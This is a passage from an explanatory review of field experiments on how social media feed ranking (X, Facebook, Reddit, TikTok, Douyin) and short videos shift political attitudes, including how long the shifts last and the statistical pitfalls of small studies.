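| Exposure to hostile posts | -91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | +3.24 | -2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the trial (0 to 100) | +2.11 | -2.48 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | -5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | -3.68 | +4.38 |

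The shifts in warmth after the trial are about 2% of the scale, and each is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 for fewer hostile posts and from -4.79 to -0.17 for more. But the two experiments had separate participants and control groups, so if hostile posts had no effect, both would produce results this clear in the expected directions only about once in 3,000 tries.

Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect of the browser extension on their experience. Re-ranking had no clear effect on how often people opened X, reposted or liked posts, so engagement data could have missed the shift in attitudes.

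Removing nearly all hostile posts was a larger change to the feed than adding a quarter more, but the two had effects of about the same size. The added posts may have been more influential because they were unlike what the recipients usually saw. The confidence intervals are wide, so this mismatch could also be due to chance.

According to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, this trial helps explain the earlier null results, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. That fits the contrast with the 2020 experiments, but that comparison spans different platforms and years, and it concerns feelings about the other party. Opinions on issues may respond differently, as the next trial on X suggests.

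### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

About three quarters of participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the trial contained two experiments. One measured the effect of switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and the other measured the reverse. The table shows the effect of being assigned to switch, compared with staying on the old feed.

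| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (percentage points) | Algorithm switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | -1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | -0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. Neither switch affected affective polarization or which party people identified with.

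Switching the algorithm off had no effect: people's score on the index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.03 to 0.06. An effect equal and opposite to the one in the other experiment would have been -0.12, which is outside that interval. A lack of data does not explain the difference, because about three times as many people took part in the experiment that switched the algorithm off.

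Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. People who switch the algorithm off keep the accounts they found through it, so their chronological feed still contains those accounts' posts. As evidence, the researchers checked what participants would see on the chronological feed at the end of the trial. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never left the chronological feed.

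This could also explain the null result for chronological feeds in 2020. Facebook users had already used the algorithmic feed before that experiment began, so any effect on their opinions and on the accounts they followed may already have happened.

But new follows are unlikely to account for the whole shift in opinion. The share of people who followed at least one conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher. If these extra followers alone had produced the average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, each would have had to move by more than 3 standard deviations. Some people who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them, but much of the shift probably came from posts that the algorithm itself supplied.

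The two groups of users may also have differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the data to make the groups similar in these respects, but they could not rule out differences in other traits, such as a desire for control. A trial that switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people would avoid this problem.

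### A small change in slant, a larger change in sources

Conservative posts made up 34.2% of political posts in the algorithmic feed, only slightly more than the 31.3% in the chronological one. The mix of sources changed more. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The shift in opinion may therefore have come as much from this change in sources as from the increase in conservative posts.

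People had also made their own feeds one-sided without the algorithm. Only 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds were conservative. The algorithm raised this to 9.3%, making their feeds slightly less one-sided. For Republicans and independents, it raised the conservative share from 52.4% to 54.2%.

Yet Democrats' opinions hardly changed, and Republicans and independents appear to have produced most of the shift. Their feeds changed less in slant than Democrats' feeds did, but they may have been more receptive to conservative posts. If this difference is real, the average opinions of the two groups moved apart, which is one form of issue polarization, even though their feelings about the parties stayed the same. The trial was too small to establish such differences between groups reliably.

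### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether better ranking could reduce polarization. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who used these sites on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
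|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | -0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
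| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | -0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, narrowing the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues describe this as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the ten-day trial on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the longer trial of the five rankings, part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

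The pooled estimate is slightly smaller than the trial's minimum detectable effect, which was about 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. This range is based on the reported p-value, which is below 0.05 and apparently above 0.01 and so implies a standard error of 0.010 to 0.014.

The researchers also tested ten primary outcomes, and the effect on polarization would not survive a strict correction for that many tests. Three of the ten were significant, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the new ranking had no effect and the outcomes were independent. So some of the effects are probably real, but the one on polarization may not be.

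The estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which makes a real effect more plausible. But the rankings shared one control group, so if that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five would look beneficial. The differences between the rankings are also too uncertain to show which works best.

Add News inserted news without deliberately removing hostile posts, yet its estimated effect was as large as that of the ranking that moved toxic posts down. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only changes in animosity matter, though the added articles may have crowded out some hostile posts. Participants apparently didn't learn much from the news, since their scores on a news knowledge test did not improve significantly.

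None of the rankings significantly changed support for political violence or empathy with the other side. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so less divisive feeds don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

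The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. The researchers also expect creators to post less divisive material if it no longer spreads as well. On the other hand, the participants were an unusual group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, so it is unlikely to have biased the comparison, but the results may still not apply to typical users.

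### Blocking politicians on a phone

A custom phone app is one way to avoid the limits of a browser extension. *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes an app called Twilly that shows people their own X timeline with some posts filtered out. In a 28-day trial around the 2024 US election, the researchers tested blocking all political content and blocking only political leaders. According to the paper's title, blocking leaders made people less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources.

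Affective polarization was also among the planned outcomes, but the trial could detect only fairly large effects on it. About half of the 1,214 people assigned to three groups dropped out, leaving roughly 200 in each group. At that size, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.28 standard deviations, ten times the pooled effect of the five alternative rankings. The dropout could also have biased the results.

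The findings from the unfiltered timelines differ from those of the 2023 trial on X. Jaidka and colleagues report that 64% of the partisan content Democrats saw came from the Republican side, as did 64.5% of the partisan content Republicans saw. X may have changed in the year between the trials, but the methods also differed. Gauthier and colleagues classified the text of each post, whereas Jaidka's team used existing scores for accounts and websites, which covered only 17% of the account appearances in the feeds.

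### Switching personalization off on TikTok and Douyin

The most relevant trials removed personalization from short-video feeds. A June 2025 SIPS conference listing, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, described a trial in progress with 700 TikTok users, some of whom had switched personalization off for two weeks. Masciantonio and Gugushvili have since reported results for 612 people from what appears to be the same trial. Switching personalization off reduced problematic use of the app but had no measurable effect on affective polarization or mental health.

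If the two groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect effects on polarization as small as about 0.23 standard deviations, or 0.16 after adjusting for earlier answers if they had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones. Even 0.16 is about six times the pooled effect that Stray and colleagues found. The result therefore counts against a large effect of two weeks without personalization, but a small one remains possible. Gauthier and colleagues' findings suggest another reason for caution, because people who had used TikTok's algorithm for years might not change their minds when personalization stops.

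A Douyin trial in 2022 had a similar result. According to its registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), participants used Douyin logged out, gave it up or used it as usual for four weeks. A seminar abstract, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), appears to report the results. Opinion polarization did not change in either treatment group. The logged-out group used Douyin less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently.

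This null result is weaker evidence than the one from TikTok. The researchers planned for only 75 people per group, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.46 standard deviations, and they registered the trial four weeks after the intervention had ended. Even giving up the app had no detectable effect, whereas leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues. Douyin may carry less political content than Facebook did, or the trial may have been too small to detect a similar effect.

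The same research group later began the larger, 750-person Douyin trial that Gao registered in 2025, but had published no results from it by early December 2026. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned a further trial that would give users information encouraging them to switch personalization off. Users who ignored this advice would dilute any effect on opinions.

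The larger trial may also fail to measure polarization as most researchers define it. Its analysis plan, in Gao, Gao and colleagues' *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, lists four questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10: whether hard work or luck brings success, whether the environment or the economy should come first, whether regulating business does more harm than good, and whether military strength or diplomacy best ensures peace. The researchers planned to ask these questions only at the end and combine the answers into one index.

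The plan doesn't mention converting answers into distances from the middle of the scale. Without that step, comparing average index scores could show that Douyin's algorithm pushes everyone in the same direction, but could miss it pushing people to opposite extremes. For example, suppose two people would answer a question about the environment with 5 and 6 without personalization, but with 2 and 9 with it. Their average is 5.5 either way, although personalization has moved their answers much further apart.

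## How long do the shifts last?

No one knows how long a shift from one-sided short videos lasts, because the most direct experiments, such as the one by Du and colleagues, have no follow-up. Research on news clips and opinion articles suggests that a shift can halve within a week or two, though part of it can last longer. In the longest trial with short-video creators, some political effects were visible after more than four months, but participants were still watching the creators.

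| When researchers measured attitudes | Study | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right after 4 minutes of videos | Incerti and colleagues | Yes |
| Right after 10 to 15 minutes | Epstein and Flores | Yes, large |
| Right after about 23 minutes | Liu and colleagues | Mostly none detected |
| At the end of five days | Alsharawy and colleagues | None detected |
| After six days of videos | Du and colleagues | Yes |
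| After about seven weeks on a different X feed | Gauthier and colleagues | Only when the algorithm was switched on |
| During and just after a trial of four and a half months | Chmel and colleagues | Some |

In every row, people were still using the assigned feed or had only recently stopped, so these studies can't show what viewers would have thought a month later.

### A week after a news clip

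Political scientists have studied more closely how long the effects of partisan news last. In July 2021, researchers randomly assigned 3,367 Americans to watch an MSNBC clip in favor of breaking up big technology companies, a Fox News clip against it, or a clip about making a fried chicken sandwich. Participants then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and answered the same question again about a week later.

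| Clip | Effect right after viewing (companies) | Effect a week later (companies) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSNBC, in favor | +0.49 | +0.23 | 47% |
| Fox News, against | -0.31 | -0.11 | 37% |

After a week, the MSNBC clip's effect was still statistically significant, but the Fox clip's was not. Only 54% of participants took the second survey, so the two columns are based on partly different groups of people.

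Written articles gave less consistent results. In a parallel experiment, MSNBC articles raised the number of companies by 0.17 at first and by 0.24 a week later. Fox articles lowered it by 0.21 at first and had almost no effect a week later. In a 2017 experiment, a Fox article against legalizing marijuana made readers 0.13 standard deviations more conservative on the issue right away and 0.21 two weeks later, although participants had chosen another article to read in between. Opinions are unlikely to have kept moving by themselves, so these swings probably reflect imprecise estimates.

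Other studies also disagree about how fast persuasion fades. In 2018, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that the effects of newspaper opinion articles fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. The effects of campaign advertising seem to fade faster. During a 2006 campaign for governor, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and how heavily television ads ran in different areas. Daily polls showed that the ads had strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences.

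One possible reason is that voters soon hear the other side. An ad for a governor competes with the opponent's ads and the evening news, while few people come across a reply to an opinion article on an obscure policy. A one-sided feed filters out opposing messages, so a shift might fade slowly while the feed continues and faster once it stops.

### When Fox News viewers watched CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a longer change in viewing. During the 2020 US election campaign, they paid some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The viewers did so for almost six hours a week over four weeks. According to Chmel and colleagues, the switch lowered viewers' ratings of Donald Trump by about 0.07 standard deviations. Their ratings of Joe Biden and their views on issues in the news each moved about 0.05 standard deviations in the liberal direction, but neither shift was statistically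 significant.

Most of the viewers returned to their old habits soon after the payments ended, and the effects faded quickly. They may have forgotten what they saw on CNN, or watching Fox News again may have changed their minds back. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare viewers who returned to Fox with others randomly assigned to watch no news.

Short-video feeds raise the same problem, because people usually go back to an app after an experiment. The app may expose them to the other side or sustain the shift. On one Chinese platform, a week-long promotion altered users' recommendations for another eight weeks. X users who had followed new accounts that the algorithm showed them would still see those accounts' posts after switching it off.

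### Four and a half months with five creators

The best evidence on sustained exposure to short-video creators comes from the trial by Chmel and colleagues during the 2024 election campaign. For each participant, software picked five creators to match that person's interests, all from one of three randomly assigned groups:

| Creators | Share of videos about politics | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
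| Political | 77% | News and progressive commentary |
| Mostly apolitical | 20% | Food, fashion or comedy, with some videos on policy |
| Non-political | 10% | Comedy, travel, animals or music |

The political creators were one-sided about the parties, with about 30% of their videos criticizing the Republican Party and 5% criticizing the Democratic Party. The mostly apolitical creators belonged to a fellowship program, the Better Internet Initiative, which paid each of them to make around ten fact-checked videos about health, climate change, the economy or democracy. These videos had a liberal message but did not support a party. Some of the researchers manage the program. They helped design the trial but had no access to the data.

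Participants in the $20 quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, which received no recommendations. The increase was only about 30% as large for people who received a recommendation alone or a recommendation plus $1 per follow. The main results therefore compare the quiz groups, which each started with about 360 people.

Even these participants saw only about 60 videos in total. The median video lasted 53 seconds for the mostly apolitical creators and 88 seconds for the political ones, so 60 videos would take about an hour or an hour and a half. The assigned creators' videos made up only about 6% of what followers of the two progressive groups watched on YouTube, so their feeds as a whole were not one-sided.

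### Knowledge, policy views and votes

The clearest effect was on political knowledge. The researchers asked about recent news that the program's policy videos had not covered, such as which state was not an election battleground. In late October, the control group got 43% of these questions right. Following political creators raised this by 19 percentage points, following mostly apolitical creators by 10, and following non-political creators by 5. In January, the gains were 14, 7 and 6 points, but the questions were different, so the declines don't necessarily mean people had forgotten anything.

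Effects on policy views were smaller. In October, followers of the mostly apolitical creators were 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than followers of the non-political ones, and followers of the political creators were 0.12 more liberal. By January, both gaps had disappeared. This looks like a persuasive effect that faded, but a comparison with the control group suggests otherwise:

| Creators followed | Policy views in October | Policy views in January |
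|---|---|---|
| Political | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Mostly apolitical | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Non-political | -0.10 | +0.04 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, and positive ones mean more liberal views than in the control group. The followers of progressive creators barely changed between October and January. The gaps between them and the non-political group closed because the non-political group, which had been more conservative than the control group before the election, no longer was.

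Chmel and colleagues suggest that this group moved right in October because the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media when conservative content was prominent. The progressive creators may have offset that influence in the other two groups. If so, the gaps may have closed after the election because that influence weakened, not because the creators' arguments lost their effect. Chance could also explain part of the pattern, since each figure in the table has a margin of error of at least 0.1. Neither progressive group differed clearly from the control group in either survey.

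Donations gave stronger evidence of an effect in January. Participants divided $100 among up to two of ten organizations, and the researchers carried out 50 randomly chosen donations. In the control group, 61% chose a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of political ones.

Followers of non-political creators were also about 6 points more likely to choose a liberal cause, so progressive content may not explain all of the increase. But on an index that also counted donations to conservative causes, both progressive groups were clearly more liberal than the non-political group, by 0.19 and 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers treat this as evidence of lasting change, but they measured donations only once, so they can't tell whether the effect had grown or shrunk since October.

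Opinions of the parties changed most among followers of political creators. Compared with the non-political group, they were 0.07 standard deviations less favorable to Republicans in October and 0.10 in January. They were also 0.13 standard deviations more favorable to Democrats in October, but this gap shrank to 0.03 by January, again largely because the non-political group changed.

The evidence on votes is weak. Followers of political creators were 6 points more likely than followers of non-political ones to say they had voted for Kamala Harris, but only about 3 points more likely than the control group. They were also 8 points less likely than the non-political group to report voting for a Democratic Senate candidate, which is hard to explain if the videos had made them more Democratic. The researchers advise caution about the Harris result. None of the creators detectably affected whether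 people voted.

The researchers made 94 planned comparisons, and the effects on knowledge and donations held up best after they corrected for this number. The effects on policy views and parties are less certain.

### Still watching after the payments stopped

The January survey came too early to show whether the effects would last after the intervention. Chmel and colleagues registered December 29, 2024, as the intervention's end date, and the survey began in early January.

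Many participants also kept watching. YouTube histories showed that they watched several of their assigned creators' videos a week after the last quiz. They were also about 40 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer questions about newer videos correctly, although they no longer earned money for this. By contrast, most of the Fox News viewers stopped watching CNN once nobody paid them.

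Participants clearly did some of the earlier viewing for the money, since they watched 9.5 times as many of these videos in weeks when a quiz was open. They may therefore have lost interest in some creators over the following months, and the trial did not track their opinions for that long.

### Why mostly apolitical creators did at least as well

The mostly apolitical creators had about the same effect on policy views as the political ones, even though only about 12 in 60 of their videos were political, compared with about 46 in 60 for the political creators. The difference in their effects on donations was also small enough to be due to chance. But the political creators had more influence on opinions of the parties, which they discussed much more often.

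Chmel and colleagues think trust is the main reason. Followers rated the mostly apolitical creators as more trustworthy than the political ones, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale in October and 0.29 in January. Viewers who enjoy a creator's recipes may be less guarded when she mentions the cost of health insurance. The effects were larger among people who felt more connected to their creators and trusted them more, but people may trust a creator more because they already agree with her. The pattern was similar but less certain when the researchers instead predicted trust from people's characteristics before the trial.

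There are two simpler explanations. The program's videos covered health, climate change, the economy and democracy, the same four subjects as the survey's main policy questions. The political creators also talked about candidates, parties and the day's news, so many of their videos had little to do with those questions. The first few videos about a policy may also persuade more than later ones, in which case 46 political videos would not have four times the effect of 12.

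The trial can't fully separate these explanations, because a viewer who follows a real creator hears certain arguments, comes to trust the person making them and begins to open the app more often. People who got similar messages by text and email instead were about 5 points more likely than the control group to donate to a liberal cause, so the messages may have some effect even without a creator. To isolate trust, researchers could have familiar and unfamiliar creators read the same script.

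### How small daily shifts could build up

A shift that fades can still matter if the feed renews it every day. Suppose a week of hostile videos lowers a viewer's rating of a politician by 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the shift has a half-life of seven days, meaning that half of what is left disappears every seven days:

remaining shift = initial shift × (1/2)^(days since the last video / half-life)

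If a shift of 0.4 points halved every week, it would fall to 0.2 points after one week, 0.1 after two, 0.05 after three and 0.025 after four. These numbers are only an illustration, because no experiment has measured the half-life of a shift caused by a short-video feed.

Now suppose the hostile videos continue, and each day's videos have the same effect. With a half-life of seven days, about 90.6% of a shift remains the next day, so the leftovers from earlier days add up:

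total effect = one day's effect × (1 + 0.906 + 0.906² + ...) ≈ 10.6 × one day's effect

If one day's videos lower the rating by 0.02 points, the total drop levels off near 0.21 points, when each day's videos only replace what has faded since the day before. The drop reaches half of that after a week and 94% after four weeks.

The half-life makes a big difference to both results:

| Half-life | What remains of a 0.4-point shift after four weeks | Eventual effect of equal daily doses |
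|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost nothing | 2 times one day's effect |
| 7 days | 0.025 points | 10.6 times |
| 30 days | 0.21 points | 43.8 times |

A single-session experiment could therefore find a tiny effect even if a daily feed had a substantial one. But it is generous to assume that each day's viewing has the same effect. If the shift has a half-life of 30 days, a daily effect of 0.1 points would eventually add up to 4.4 points, more than the whole range of the scale.

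Later exposures probably add less to the shift, as they did in the search experiment by Epstein and colleagues. Matthew Levendusky found something similar with partisan news. A second exposure to like-minded articles polarized readers further, but by less than the first had. The effect of a feed that repeats the same accusation may therefore level off well below the multiples in the table.

A single half-life may also be the wrong model for how shifts fade. If a 0.4-point shift followed the pattern that Coppock and colleagues found for opinion articles, it would fall to 0.2 points after ten days and still be about 0.2 after a month. With a seven-day half-life, it would fall to 0.15 points after ten days and 0.02 after a month. The pattern Coppock and colleagues found may arise because part of a shift fades quickly and the rest lasts. For example, viewers may soon lose the anger that a clip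 provoked but remember a fact from it.

### What would settle the half-life?

The news clips show why one follow-up isn't enough to establish how long a shift lasts. The effect of the MSNBC clip fell from 0.49 to 0.23 companies in a week, which implies a half-life of about 6.5 days. But the 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from 0.05 to 0.40, so even if the first estimate were exact, the half-life could be anywhere from 2 to 26 days. With only two measurements, researchers also can't tell whether the rest of the effect would have kept fading.

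A better experiment would randomly assign people to a one-sided or balanced feed for a week. The researchers would then survey a different random group of participants immediately and one, two and four weeks after the feed ended, so that no one's answers were influenced by an earlier survey. They would also record what people watched after the experimental feed ended, since a shift may last only because people's usual feeds reinforce it.

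Such follow-ups quickly become expensive. The table assumes a half-life of seven days, ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the usual 80% power, with no adjustment for earlier ratings.

| Weeks since the last video | Remaining shift (points) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 98 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 393 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 25,120 |

If a small study found no shift after four weeks, the shift could therefore have either vanished or faded to 0.025 points. The result could still rule out a shift that had hardly faded.

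To measure build-up, researchers would also have to vary the number of days people spend with the feed, which may be even harder. In the 2017 marijuana experiment, two articles did not have a clearly larger effect than one, but the estimates were too imprecise to show much. The researchers calculated that even the simplest version of this test, using only Fox News articles, would need about 12,000 people if the second article added as much as the first, and more if it added less.

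## How large are the shifts, and why do studies disagree?

In most trials with short videos, viewers' average judgment shifted by at most about 7% of the rating scale, and sometimes by no detectable amount. Two experiments that compared opposite feeds found larger gaps, of 14% and 28%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared, some from how little viewers knew about the subject, and less from viewing time.

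### The main results on one scale

The table gives each shift as a share of the scale's range, so 5% equals 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. For opposite feeds, it gives the difference between their effects.

| Study | Comparison | Dose | When measured | People | Shift (% of range) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Positive feed, before and after | 6 one-minute clips per figure | After six days | 24 | +4 | Not reported |
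| Du and colleagues | Negative feed, before and after | Same | Same | 24 | -10 | Not reported |
| Du and colleagues | Opposite feeds | Same | Same | 24 | 14 | Not reported |
| Epstein and Flores | Opposite video orders | 10 to 15 minutes | Right after | 959, with controls | 28 | About 1.3 |
| Incerti and colleagues | Influencers or placebo, forced | 4 minutes | Right after | About 1,200 | +6 | About 0.2 |
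| Incerti and colleagues | Influencers or placebo, free choice | About 2 of 4 minutes | Right after | About 4,500 | +7 | About 0.2 |
| Incerti and colleagues | State media or placebo, free choice | About 2 of 4 minutes | Right after | About 4,400 | -3 | About -0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced recommender | 23 minutes | Right after | 1,650 to 2,715 per study | 0 to 5 | Not reported |
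| Alsharawy and colleagues | Partisan or non-political clips | Five days | At the end | 232 | None detected | None detected |
| Chmel and colleagues | Progressive or non-political creators | About ten weeks | During the trial | About 360 per group | No conversion | 0.12 to 0.15 |

The 28% comes from participants' ratings of their overall impression of each candidate on a 10-point scale. In the first experiment by Epstein and Flores, impressions of the favored candidate rose by 0.35 points (4% of the range), while impressions of his rival fell by 2.19 points (24%). The rise matches the one Du and colleagues found after positive feeds, but the fall is more than twice as large as theirs. In both experiments, ratings started about two thirds of the way up the scale, which left more room for them to fall than to rise.

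Only some of these studies' results can be converted to standard deviations. Epstein and Flores report standard deviations of about 1.9 points for the first ratings, so their gap of 2.54 points is about 1.3 standard deviations. For favorability towards China, the standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. Du and colleagues give no such figures, but if their ratings had a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2 points, the gap between opposite feeds would be between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations.

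Liu and colleagues compared people within one third of the sample at a time, such as conservatives. Opinions vary less within a third than across the whole sample, so standardizing would make the shifts look larger. Chmel and colleagues combined several questions into weighted indexes with no natural minimum or maximum, so their results can't be expressed as a share of a range.

### Opposite feeds and a mild tilt

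Comparing two opposite feeds gives roughly double the difference found by comparing one feed with a placebo. If praise and criticism are equally strong, a gap of 14% between the feeds means that each moves viewers by 7%. The influencer clips moved opinions of China by the same amount compared with a placebo feed, so the two experiments agree more closely than they appear to from their headline numbers.

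The choice of comparison can also account for most of the null results of Liu and colleagues. In the week-long experiment, one feed had only positive videos about a figure and the other had none, a difference of 100 percentage points. The slanted recommender changed the share of liberal videos that people chose by only 6 points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Suppose the shift in opinion is proportional to the difference in what people watch:

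expected shift = 14% × difference in the share of videos from one side

Even if opinions on the minimum wage were as easy to move as opinions of Isaac Newton, the slanted recommender would be expected to move liberals by only about 0.8% of the range and conservatives by about 1.7%. The studies could reliably detect only shifts of 2 to 4%, so they would usually have found no effect.

The effect of the assigned first video provides a rough check on this reasoning. With the slanted recommender, starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one changes the expected share of conservative videos by about 39 percentage points, so the formula gives a shift of about 5%. Liu and colleagues report first-video effects two or three times as large as the smallest recommender effect they could detect, or roughly 4 to 12%.

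The formula assumes proportionality, but the first few videos may well count for more than later ones. It also doesn't fit the two significant recommender effects, 3% and 5%. Chance may have inflated them, or some viewers may have been easier to persuade than the formula assumes.

### How much viewers already knew

Epstein and Flores found twice the gap that Du and colleagues did. Both teams compared opposite feeds, so the choice of comparison can't explain the difference. Prior knowledge might, since Epstein and Flores's participants barely knew the candidates, while Du and colleagues' viewers were moderately familiar with the figures. But Epstein and Flores also measured opinions within minutes, and their videos covered only two people, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason.

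Opinions on familiar issues have less room to move. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026), which urges researchers to work out plausible effects before a study, points out that many people already answer 1 or 5 on a five-point scale when asked contentious political questions, and stay there. If half of viewers do so and one in ten of the others moves one point, the average shift is 0.05 points, or about 1% of the range.

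The paper compares this kind of reasoning with a real survey by Andrew Gelman and Yotam Margalit. They asked 1,700 people twice, a year apart, about their opinions and whom they knew, to learn, for example, whether knowing a gay person affects views on same-sex marriage. Most estimated effects were between 0.05 and 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If knowing someone personally shifts opinions by 1 to 2.5% of the range, a few clips about gun control would have to be very persuasive to shift them more.

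Familiarity doesn't always protect an opinion, however, as the flattering montages of Donald Trump showed.

### Choice, viewing time and the survey question

The most direct test of forced viewing, a common explanation for large effects, gives it little support. In that experiment, by Incerti and colleagues, influencer clips raised favorability slightly more among people who could skip them. The difference was 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance.

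Liu and colleagues suggest that letting viewers choose their videos weakens persuasion because fewer people watch the opposing videos that could change their minds. This may matter more for gun control, where viewers know which side they want to hear, than for clips of Chinese trains.

The amount of viewing does not explain the differences between trials either. Four minutes of video about China moved opinions more than any shift detected after five days of partisan clips, and 10 minutes about two Australians produced the largest shift in the table. More viewing can have a larger effect within a single trial, usually with diminishing returns, but differences in subject and comparison hide that pattern across trials.

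The survey question matters more. In the free-choice group of Incerti and colleagues, the same influencer clips had very different effects on agreement with different statements:

| Statement | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| I admire the Chinese economy | +0.37 |
| The Chinese political system is legitimate | +0.22 |
| The United States should cooperate closely with China on trade | +0.11 |
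| The United States should cooperate closely with China on security | +0.09 |

The last estimate is not clearly different from zero. Effects were largest for statements about Chinese prosperity, the subject of the most persuasive clips, and shrank as the statements became more about American policy. Among people who had to watch every clip, admiration for China's economy also rose most, but the results for the other statements fit this pattern less closely.

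An index that averages several questions can obscure a large change in one of them. If a video moves the answer to one of eight questions by 16% of its range and doesn't change the others, the index moves by only 2%. At a reviewer's suggestion, Liu and colleagues looked at some individual questions from their first three studies. They found patterns consistent with the slanted recommender changing how conservatives understood the minimum wage. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding would need to be confirmed in a new study before researchers could rely on it.

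### The messenger and guesses about the study

A video's source, or the material that comes with it, can change the direction of a shift as well as its size. In the China trial, the average shift across all the pro-China videos would be about +2% of the range, which matches neither the effect of the influencers' videos nor that of the state media's.

Participants' guesses about the study's purpose could have inflated the largest result in the table, because Epstein and Flores asked them the same questions shortly before and right after the videos. Disguising the slant left the shift unchanged, so noticing the slant doesn't seem to have caused it. But participants can work out what researchers expect without objecting to it.

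Participants' eagerness to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the backlash in the China trial. Incerti and colleagues warned all participants in advance about content from the Chinese government, and those who watched state media became less favorable to China. Participants who wanted to confirm that propaganda works would have reported more favorable views.

### Why small studies overstate effects

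A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. When the true effect is small, its significant results are therefore exaggerations. Suppose a one-sided feed truly raises ratings by 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Many teams run the same experiment with two equal groups:

| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates |
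|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With 50 people per group, statistically significant results overstate the effect almost fivefold on average, and about one in eleven is in the wrong direction. Journals or researchers can cause this without cheating, just by paying more attention to significant results than to the rest.

The experiment by Du and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem. If their comparison across the ten figures used each figure's average, a gap of less than roughly 0.4 points, or 10% of the range, would not have been statistically significant. The true gap could be considerably smaller than the 0.56 points they reported, and the close match with the China trial may be partly luck.

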